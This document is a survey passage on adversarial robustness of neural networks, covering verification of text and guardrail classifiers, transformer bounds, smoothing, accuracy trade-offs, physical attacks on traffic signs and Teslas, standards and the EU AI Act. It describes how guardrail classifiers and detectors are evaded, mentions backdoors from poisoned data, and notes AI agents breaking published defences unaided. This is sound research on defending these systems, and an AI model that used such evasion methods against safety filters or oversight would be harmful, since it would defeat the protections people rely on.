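|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | within 0.005 of each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot | within 0.05 of each sentence | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Robot | around variants with changed words | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical | within 0.005 of each sentence | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical | within 0.05 of each sentence | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical | around rewritten sentences | 50.09% | 28.74% |

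The smallest boxes are easy to verify but nearly useless, because they contain so few variants. For medical questions, only ten of the 11,209 variants fell inside one. Boxes around actual paraphrases contained more variants than boxes of a fixed size of 0.05, and more of them could be verified. Marabou, a complete verifier, verified 11.69% of the paraphrase boxes for robot questions and 61.57% for medical ones.

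Even these figures may overstate how well the method works. The last column includes variants inside boxes that ERAN could not verify, so the share with a guarantee is lower. The software also generated the test variants using many of the same kinds of change found in the paraphrases that defined the boxes, and real users may phrase things differently.

A box can also contain sentences that belong to another class. Casadio and colleagues used a language model to rephrase a message whose writer asked whether they were talking to a human. The model returned "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about identity. If this sentence's embedding lies inside the box, a classifier proven robust over the box must misclassify it.

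Most points in a box match no sentence, which makes counterexamples hard to interpret. Suppose a classifier labels a text toxic when x1 − x2 is above zero. Two toxic texts with embeddings (1, 0) and (3, 2) both score 1, but the box around them also contains (1, 2), which scores −1, so the verifier reports a failure. Rotating the box to follow the line between the two texts would exclude that point, but in many dimensions even a rotated box contains many points that match no sentence.

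In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tested guardrail classifiers, which filter harmful messages to and from language models. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and the larger Llama-3.1-8B, and drew rotated boxes around the internal representations of 10,000 toxic texts. The last step of each classifier is a weighted sum, so a simple formula gives the exact lowest score in a box. Every box contained a point that the classifier would call harmless.

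There may be no toxic message that produces these points, since nobody can convert them back into text. Calling them safety holes, as Kezins and colleagues do, is therefore too strong. The boxes also missed many real messages. For Llama, a single box built from 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23 of 100 others.

### Why attention is hard to bound

Proving a property of the whole language model would close part of this gap, since the proof could start from the words instead of from an embedding of the sentence. The main obstacle is attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different words. For each pair of words, it multiplies two lists of numbers and adds up the products to get a score s. It then turns the scores for one word into weights:

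weight of word j = exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s_k) over all words k)

Each word also has a third list of numbers, and the output is the average of these lists, using these weights. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) passes linear bounds through all of these steps, and each step can loosen the bounds.

Products are particularly hard to bound because both factors depend on the input. For example, if both factors equal x, which lies between −1 and 1, their product is never negative, but interval bounds allow any value from −1 to 1. A verifier can make a ReLU exactly linear by splitting it into two cases, but no number of splits makes a product of two varying numbers linear.

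Attention weights also make a verifier's bounds less precise. Suppose a word attends to two others, each with a weight between 0.3 and 0.7 and a value of 10. The weights always add up to 1, so the output is exactly 10. A verifier that ignores this constraint gets a range from 6 to 14. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes a method that includes it.

Bounds have since improved. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) extended zonotopes to attention in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) certified significantly more cases with tighter bounds on the attention weights. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used adjustable bounds in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* to verify many cases that earlier methods could not. The advantage over those methods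 grows with network depth.

Results for GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, are much weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether the model still chooses the same next word or word fragment, out of 50,257 options, when its input vectors change slightly. At a perturbation size of 0.002, it certifies 40% of 50 samples. Changes this small may not reach any other word's vector, so the certificate may not cover replacing even one word.

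The method is also not a strict proof, because it relies on an estimated error multiplied by a safety factor. The researchers chose a factor of 2 after a factor of 1.5 produced some false certificates, and they found no false certificates in 450 checks with the larger factor. But those checks used only 150 different samples, so even under ideal conditions the 3/n rule would allow an error rate of up to 2%.

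Another option is to simplify the model until a proof is possible. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces the mechanism that handles quotation marks in a GPT-2-sized model with a short symbolic program. It then proves properties of that mechanism for a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, but not for the original GPT-2. Ladner and colleagues also cite *ZonoGPT* by Duong, Le and Nguyen (2026), which works towards representing sets of values in a way that suits large GPT models.

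### Statistical guarantees for text

Sampling avoids the problem of bounding attention because it only requires running the model. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) measured how often a label stays the same when words are replaced at random. The probability of this was above 0.9 for 90.66% of the perturbation sets. Yet for almost every text, attacks found nearby word replacements that changed the label.

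Smoothing can give a guarantee against such attacks. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words with random synonyms many times and takes the class that the classifier predicts most often. The guarantee depends on how many synonyms the original word shares with the attacker's replacement. Suppose every word has five equally likely versions, and a word and its replacement have four of them in common. Replacing one word then lowers the top class's share of the predictions by at most 20 percentage points. With two replaced words the overlap is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so the share falls by at most 36 points, and with three it falls by at most 48.8. A class that starts with 90% of the predictions therefore keeps its majority after two replacements but may lose it after three.

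Ye and colleagues applied this to BERT without looking inside the model. As with images, the guarantee applies to the vote and holds only with high probability. It covers only the listed synonyms. *CertMoE* (2026) extends smoothing to mixture-of-experts language models, which use only some of their parts to process each piece of text.

Kezins and colleagues offer a different kind of statistical guarantee for their guardrail classifiers. They fit a combination of bell curves to the representations of toxic texts, then calculate how likely a point drawn from those curves is to score above the threshold. With the threshold that best balances missed toxic texts against false alarms, they report a coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A much stricter threshold raises BERT's coverage to 100% but may also block more harmless messages. These percentages depend on how well the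 curves fit. They describe messages that resemble the collected ones, and someone trying to evade the filter can write a different kind of message.

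## How the measures compare, and what robustness costs

On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, the best network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The best verified accuracy that Ladner and colleagues report at the same limit is 35.49%. These figures belong to different networks, so the 40 points between them are not the gap between an upper and a lower bound for a single network. The verified network classifies only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, so its worst-case accuracy cannot be higher than that.

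### Attacks and proofs on the same network

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports both tests for pairs of networks with the same seven-layer design. In each pair, a "teacher" network goes through adversarial training. A "student" then learns to give attacked images the class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean ones, while an interval bound in its loss makes it easier to verify. The attack is AutoAttack, and the verifier is α,β-CROWN:

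| Images and limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

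At 8/255, the student's true worst-case accuracy is between 35.84% and 36.69%, so a better verifier could raise the proven figure by less than one point. The teacher's is between about 0% and 41.99%. The 0% figure is rough, because it comes from the verifier proving none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Even if the verifier could prove a quarter of all images, it would fail on all ten about 6% of the time.

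The gap between the leaderboard record and the student's verified accuracy has roughly three parts. The teacher, a much smaller network, is about 33 points below the record. The student is another five points below the teacher because it was trained to be verifiable. Less than one point comes from images that neither the attack nor the verifier settled. Verified accuracy at 8/255 is therefore low mainly because the verifiable networks are weak, not because the proofs are loose.

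Loose proofs matter much more for networks that were not trained to be verified. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) compares lower bounds on the margin under ℓ2 changes with the lowest margins that PGD found. α-CROWN's bounds were extremely loose in almost all cases, especially for large networks. The paper's own method narrowed the gap significantly.

Attacks and proofs can also rank two networks differently. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* compares its method with CC-DIST, which copies the teacher's internal features instead of its output probabilities. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the CC-DIST network has higher accuracy under attack (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower verified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%), so either network could be the more robust one.

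SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network, reaches a verified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255, higher than the 35.49% figure. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the undisputed leaders at this limit and leaves SortNet out of its comparison of ReLU networks.

### From one distance to another

Robustness under one distance only partly carries over to another. Suppose a second network assigns class A whenever x1 + x2 is above 0.7. At (1, 0.5), the sum has to fall by 0.8 to change the class, so the ℓ∞ radius is 0.4 and the ℓ2 radius is 0.57. Both radii of the example network are 0.5, so it is more robust than the second network under ℓ∞ but less robust under ℓ2.

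The usual limits for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and each allows changes that the other rules out. The ℓ2 limit lets a single value change by 0.5, far more than 8/255, but if all 3,072 values change equally, it allows only 2.3/255 each. An ℓ0 limit restricts how many values change, not how much, so it can allow one value to go from 0 to 1. That is a change of 1 in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, which exceeds both usual limits, so results at those limits don't cover it.

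Talluri reports a 23.5-point gap between the average and worst-case robustness of leading networks under several types of change. Other figures in that paper conflict, so the exact size is uncertain, but one would expect a gap from the geometry.

### Attacks, corruptions and natural shifts

In *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 ImageNet models. For each model, they measured how much of its clean accuracy it kept under attack, under the ImageNet-C corruptions, and on images from other domains, such as sketches and silhouettes. Robustness to attacks had no statistically significant correlation with either of the other two measures.

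Comparisons between groups of similar models show how the three can come apart. The last three columns give the share of clean accuracy that the models kept:

| Change | Clean accuracy | Attacks | Corruptions | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to adversarial training | 82% → 74% | 12% → 52% | 66% → 62% | 60% → 63% |
| Ordinary to vision-language models | 81% → 74% | 18% → 10% | 62% → 60% | 56% → 100% |
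| Transformers, smaller to larger training set | 81% → 84% | 21% → 17% | 69% → 75% | 61% → 69% |
| Ordinary training to a long modern recipe | 79% → 80% | 12% → 47% | 50% → 6% | 52% → 31% |

Vision-language models, which learn from captioned images, are as accurate on the other domains as on ordinary photographs, but they resist attacks less well than ordinary models. Adversarial training greatly improves resistance to attacks and barely changes the other measures. The three-point difference it makes on other domains is not statistically significant, though Hesse and colleagues count it as an improvement.

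The models in the last row did not train on adversarial examples, yet they appear almost as robust to attacks as models that did. The score combines a single-step attack with PGD, and gradient masking can make both attacks fail. Hesse and colleagues say that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions overall, but I would want AutoAttack results for these models before believing the 47%.

Some changes help on all three measures. Models that first learned from unlabelled images and then trained fully on ImageNet kept more of their accuracy under attack (24% versus 16%), under corruption (73% versus 67%) and on other domains (73% versus 58%).

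The size of the perturbations used in training may matter too. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) notes earlier findings that adversarial training can make a network less robust to distribution shift, but reports counterexamples with smaller perturbations. A developer who needs robustness to both attacks and distribution shift has to test for both.

### The price in clean accuracy

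Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary network would achieve. Bunzel calculated the difference for 186 networks on RobustBench. These are the mean gaps in percentage points:

| Images and limit | Best ordinary network | Same or similar design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
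| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The first column of gaps overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary networks often have better designs than the robust ones. The second column compares more similar networks, but 94 of its 184 matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 and used the smaller WideResNet-40-8 instead. The third column avoids this problem, but it includes only nine networks for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and ten for CIFAR-100.

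Even comparing networks of exactly the same design does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. For ImageNet, Bunzel's accuracies for the ordinary networks come from an older training recipe, while some of the robust networks were trained with newer recipes. That may be why one robust ImageNet network beats its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points.

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary ImageNet networks has narrowed over time. The mean clean accuracy of robust networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The accuracy of the best ordinary network rose by only about 3.5 points in the same period.

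Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. The record-holding robust network on CIFAR-10 has 93.6% clean accuracy, against 99.5% for the best ordinary network. If attacks always fool the ordinary network and succeed against the robust one as often as AutoAttack does, the robust network makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. This threshold treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a successful attack does far more damage than an ordinary mistake, the robust network can be the better choice even when attacks are much rarer.

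Proofs also take a lot of computing time. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,585 hours verifying their selected SABR networks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 227 hours and did not change which networks ranked highest.

### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, however good the training. Their argument uses data with one reliable input and many weak ones. In a version with invented numbers, the classes are + and −, and the reliable input is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Each of the 100 weak inputs is a random number with a mean of 0.3 for class + or −0.3 for class −, and a standard deviation of 1.

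A classifier that averages the weak inputs is right 99.9% of the time, because the noise mostly cancels out. But an attacker with ε = 0.6 can shift every weak input to the other class's mean, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the sign of the reliable input is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Combining the inputs does not solve the problem. After the attack, the weak inputs of a + example look exactly like those of an unaltered − example. If the reliable input points to + and the weak ones to −, the classifier has to choose. Trusting the weak inputs gives high clean accuracy but fails under attack, and trusting the reliable one does the opposite. If the reliable input is right with probability p, the limit is:

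robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × clean error rate

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99.9% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most about 2%.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* (2020) that real images from different classes are more than 2ε apart in the standard collections they examined. A classifier could therefore, in principle, label every image and all its altered versions correctly. They attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods.

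This reply is weaker than it looks, because the images in a collection can be separated even when the classes they come from are not. In the invented case, the chance that two random examples from opposite classes are within 2ε of each other is about 10⁻²⁶. A collection of 60,000 examples would almost certainly pass the separation test, even though the trade-off provably exists for that data.

Hesse and colleagues think their results support Yang and colleagues, because clean accuracy and robustness to attacks were positively correlated across the 326 models. But those models differ in size, design and training data, and a better design can improve both accuracy and robustness. In the same study's comparison of similar models, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by eight points.

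An experiment in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* controls for more of these differences. Two student models with the same design learned from the same robust teacher on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The student trained only on clean images reached 81.32% clean accuracy and 0.52% robust accuracy. The student trained on attacked images reached 77.08% and 41.64%, which is about 4 points lower in clean accuracy and about 41 points higher in robust accuracy.

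Other results show that current networks have not reached any fundamental limit. In the same paper, reducing the weight on interval bounds during training raised both clean and robust accuracy, and it also raised verified accuracy up to a point. The evidence supports a trade-off under today's methods, but neither side has shown how much of it would remain under the best possible training.

### Scaling laws and altered images that fool people

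Human performance might seem to prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated how much adversarial training could gain from larger networks and more data, then tested whether human performance does prove this, using CIFAR-10.

They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted formulas to the results. A simplified version is:

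loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated. More parameters and data shrink the first two terms, but E remains. The full formula also includes the quality of the synthetic images. It predicts that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computing power.

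Bartoldson and colleagues used the formulas for planning and reached a then-record 73.71% with 500 million training samples. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder also beat it by about a percentage point with the same amount of training computation.

The predicted ceiling is much less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors. Their largest training run used a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates to nearly a billion times more computation than they tested. It also assumes the same kind of network and training, and a better method could scale differently.

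Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three people classified the altered versions of these images with about 64% accuracy on average, 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would classify all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Changing the answer on an invalid image is arguably correct, but the benchmark counts it as a failure. Excluding these images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

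The three people were members of the research team, and some of the images were probably unclear before the attack. The attack also targeted the network, so 90.46% is not a worst case for people. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat 100% as the target at 8/255. It also weakens Yang and colleagues' reply, because if a change within ε can make people see a horse as a deer, the two classes are not fully separate at that limit.

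### Robust networks and human categories

Adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape to classify images, as people mainly do. Hesse and colleagues tested models on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Adversarially trained models chose by shape 72% of the time, compared with 29% for ordinary ones.

Reznik and colleagues showed generated pictures to 60 people and found a large remaining difference between robust networks and people. In their best-known result, each of four robust networks matched people's choices only about half the time. This is partly a product of the design. The two networks behind each picture always disagreed, and every human answer matched exactly one of them, so the average over the four networks had to be 50%. The evidence for a difference is that no network did clearly better than the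 others, although one with human-like categories could have.

Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree with people significantly more often. However, all 17 came from the top of the leaderboard, so this comparison could have missed a relationship that exists across a wider range of networks.

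These disagreements do not contradict the networks' robust accuracy, because the pictures were not small alterations of photographs. Adversarial training controls what a network does close to its training images but gives little guidance about where the boundaries between categories should lie farther away.

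## Deployed systems, standards and law

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker gives the network a digital file and controls every value in it. Outside the laboratory, an attacker usually has to alter a physical object and does not choose the angle or light in which a camera photographs it.

### Attacks on physical objects

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio showed in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) that small alterations can survive a camera. They printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone, and the classifier still got many of the photographs wrong. Later attacks plan for changing conditions by lowering the average margin over many simulated views:

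minimise over δ: the average over t of margin(t(x + δ))

Here δ is the alteration to the object and t is a random change of angle, distance or lighting. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) used this method to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" from most viewpoints.

An alteration has to be larger to work in many conditions. Suppose the lighting shifts x2 in the example network by up to 0.2 up or down. To flip the label every time, an attacker at (1, 0.5) must lower x2 by more than 0.7 instead of 0.5. But a physical attacker has less need to keep the change small, because people ignore stickers and graffiti. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier read it as a different sign of their choice in every laboratory image and in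 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

Commercial systems, like research networks, have failed in staged tests. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab used three small stickers on the road to steer a Tesla towards the oncoming lane. A year later, researchers at McAfee used tape to lengthen the middle bar of the "3" on a 35 mph sign, and an older Tesla read it as 85.

Attack results don't carry over well from one product to another. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on commercial traffic sign recognition systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Some attacks worked every time against one function of one system, but the overall success rate was much lower than the original papers suggest. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory, so hiding it in a few frames is not enough.

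### Recorded incidents

The best records of deliberate evasion come from spam and content filters. Spammers replace letters with lookalikes and insert invisible characters. Google reported in 2023 that Gmail's spam filter caught 38% more spam and raised 19.4% fewer false alarms after it adopted a text encoding that tolerates these changes. After the Christchurch mosque attack in 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video within 24 hours and found more than 800 visibly different versions, some of which users had probably edited for reasons other than evasion. Facebook's systems were mostly matching copies of known footage, a different task from classification that depends on stability in the same way.

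The best-known public case involving antivirus software is another demonstration. In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber added text from a video game to malicious files, and the machine-learning product Cylance then rated most of them as harmless.

Unstable labels have also contributed to a death when no one was attacking the system. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. Its software then switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier movements each time the label changed, so it failed to predict her path. The board named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. In 2024, US regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's driving software after four crashes in sun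 glare, fog or dust, one of them fatal. Opening the investigation did not establish what caused the crashes.

### How real attackers work

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022) that most real attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams therefore give little priority to defences against adversarial examples. For one of three case studies, they inspected phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector. The phishers had blurred, cropped or hidden company logos, which requires no knowledge of the detector's network.

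Evidence like this covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and a carefully computed evasion may leave no trace. Still, later studies mostly support the argument. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that research often assumes attackers have more access than real systems give them. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed phishing pages to 470 people. Most pages altered to evade a detector fooled people about as well as unaltered ones. People tended to overlook even large changes such as a new background, so phishers have little reason to keep pixel changes within 8/255.

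The argument depends on how much effort an attack takes, and that effort is falling. AI agents can already break some published defences without human help, so a gradient-based attack may soon take a criminal no more effort than blurring a logo.

### Domains and thresholds in ISO/IEC 24029

Both ISO/IEC documents on robustness testing begin with the domain, the set of inputs that a system is meant to handle. *ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023*, the standard on formal methods, requires developers to describe the domain with clearly defined attributes. Its example for face detection includes faces that measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, usually with more than 70% of each face visible.

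The ISO draft on statistical methods spells out the later steps in more detail:

1. Describe the perturbations that the system is likely to meet, with their type, range and intensity, and justify the list.
2. Set a threshold for each robustness property before testing. A developer who can't do this at the outset must do it during development, using a baseline measurement.
3. Compare the result in each part of the domain with the threshold for that part. As far as practical, the test data should be independent of the training data in content.
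4. Test each perturbation separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations.
5. Check the thresholds again after a change of hardware, software or numerical precision.
6. During use, regularly collect new data and test against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

The fourth step can change whether a network passes. For example, the example network could be tested on ten inputs, with x1 = 1 and x2 from 0.1 to 1.0, and a largest acceptable drop in accuracy of 25 percentage points. A fault that subtracts 0.25 from x2 lowers accuracy by 20 points, and one that halves x2 does not lower it, so the network passes both tests. Halving x2 and then subtracting 0.25 flips four of the ten labels, so accuracy drops by 40 points and the network fails.

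The fifth step, the retest, matters because developers often convert a network to less precise numbers so that it runs on a small device. Even adding the same numbers in a different order can change a rounded result. The draft only recommends this retest, but it requires setting thresholds and monitoring in use.

A network that keeps learning after release needs tests on both its old and its new data. The system around the network may also provide robustness, for example by handing control to a person when an input looks unfamiliar. The tester then measures how reliably the system recognises such inputs.

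ISO still listed the third part as a draft under development in June 2026, two months after the vote closed, so these details may change.

The draft contains no numerical pass mark, so the network above would have passed if its developer had chosen a threshold of 50 points. Developers must justify their threshold in advance, which makes such a lenient choice harder, but only if someone independent reads the justification.

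The draft is weakest on attacks. Its short clause on adversarial robustness calls for the error rate at a fixed perturbation size and names the fast gradient sign method and PGD as ways to find the perturbations, but it does not mention adaptive attacks or checks for gradient masking. Croce and Hein's tests showed that a network can score well under PGD and have no robustness, so a tester who followed the clause exactly could pass such a network.

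### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary guide to the attacks themselves in March 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It classifies them by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that predict or classify, the three main types are:

- evasion, which alters an input to a finished model
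- poisoning, which corrupts the training data or the model
- privacy attacks, which extract information about the data or the model

The robustness measures in the earlier sections cover only evasion and accidental changes to inputs. A network can have high verified accuracy and still contain a backdoor, a hidden rule learned from poisoned training data that changes the label when a particular pattern appears in the input. The proof of robustness remains valid despite the backdoor if adding the pattern takes the input outside the perturbation set.

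NIST's guide lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as defences against evasion attacks, and discusses the limits of each. Like the ISO draft, it leaves the user to choose the perturbation size and the required score.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. These include systems that screen job applicants or act as safety components in medical devices.

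Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats accidental and deliberate changes separately. Its robustness requirement is that a system be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings, which backup systems can help to achieve. Its cybersecurity requirement covers adversarial examples, which developers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to. A test in fog is therefore evidence of robustness under the Act, while an AutoAttack result is evidence of cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) examines this difference between legal and technical language and identifies shortcomings in the provisions.

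The article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no ε, test or minimum score. Developers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and the Act's article on transparency requires them to include the level of robustness they tested.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for the first group of high-risk systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted that July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

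### The missing European standard

The EU attributed the delay partly to late technical standards. A developer who follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

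Work on a separate European standard for AI robustness has barely begun. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC first covered accuracy and robustness in a single draft, and the comment period on the Serbian version closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS. Accuracy now has its own draft, which StandICT.eu lists as prEN 18229-4. The robustness project, EN 18229-5, has a start date of 4 August 2026, according to Germany's standards institute, DIN.

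That leaves less than 16 months before the first deadline. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up the AI standards by skipping the final vote when the public enquiry on a draft is positive. Comments from that enquiry can then be addressed only in the next edition, so the first version of a standard may contain known weaknesses.

Work on attacks is further along. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, went to public enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh lists it for publication in January 2027. According to its summary, the standard will provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure deals adequately with a vulnerability. Testers could then use these criteria to check the general requirements of Article 15, though not necessarily against a fixed score.

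*AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, reports that one major standard written for the EU AI Act was complete by July 2026. The standard covers quality management, or how a company organises its work, and does not measure a network's robustness. In the meantime, developers can use non-binding guides such as the one on robustness from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency.

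Setting a single ε in law would make little sense, because a change of 0.25 leaves a handwritten digit readable but could hide a tumour in a scan. A standard could still require developers to publish the perturbation set, the attack or verifier, and the result for each perturbation, so that buyers can compare systems. The ISO draft requires developers to document much of this but not to publish it.

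### Formal methods in aviation

Aviation regulators have more experience with mathematical proofs about software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied such proofs for neural networks in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023). Their test case was a network that uses sensor data to estimate the remaining useful life of a bearing in aircraft equipment.

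The network estimates a bearing's remaining life as a number instead of assigning a class, so the analysis concerned how far that estimate could move. It covered two kinds of property. Stability means that a limited change in the sensor readings changes the estimate by no more than a set amount. Monotonicity means that signs of greater wear never raise the estimated life. Engineers can derive such limits from the physics of the bearing, but a limit such as 8/255 on changes to a photograph has no similar physical basis. As with classifiers, a proof of both properties would not show that the estimate is accurate.

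Aircraft have their own safety law, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. Under the AI Act, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* notes that the 2026 regulation also amended the aviation law.

### Proofs about rotation, fog and stickers

*ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023* suggests verifying a network against weather and similar changes through "proxy specifications", meaning mathematical stand-ins for the real condition. A pixel distance is a poor stand-in for most of them. Light fog can be written as:

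x′ = (1 − t) × x + t × g

Here g is the brightness of the fog and t is its thickness, from 0 to 1. With white fog and t = 0.3, a black pixel becomes about 76 steps brighter, far beyond the usual limit of 8. But t is the only unknown, so a developer can add this formula to the front of the network as an extra layer and verify the combined network with t as its only input. The proof would cover only uniform fog, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

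The same applies to rotation. If the two inputs of the example network are the coordinates of a point, rotating (1, 0.5) around the origin by up to 20 degrees clockwise or 60 degrees anticlockwise leaves the label at A. A proof based on ℓ∞ distance can't show this robustness, because it would need an ε of at least 0.93 to cover all the rotated points, and the label can change once ε exceeds 0.5.

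For real images, *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) calculates upper and lower limits for each pixel as linear functions of the rotation angle, then passes these limits through the network with linear relaxation. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) uses smoothing instead. It certifies many closely spaced angles with noisy copies of the image, and the certified regions cover the angles in between. On ImageNet, this gave a certified accuracy of 30.4% for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way.

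Camera movement is harder because the picture depends on the distance to every object in view. The indoor networks in the 2026 verification competition had proofs only for movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. In *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) add random noise to the camera's position instead of to the pixels. This gives a guarantee in terms of real movement, but requires a three-dimensional model of the scene.

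Modelling stickers requires a different perturbation set, in which a small region may change by any amount. PatchCleanser (Xiang and colleagues, 2022) covers parts of the image with masks. If the network gives the correct label under every pair of masks from a suitable set, no single patch up to a given size can change the system's answer. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 62.1% for a square patch covering 2% of the image. The stop sign in the 2018 experiment had several stickers, so a guarantee for one patch would not have applied to it.

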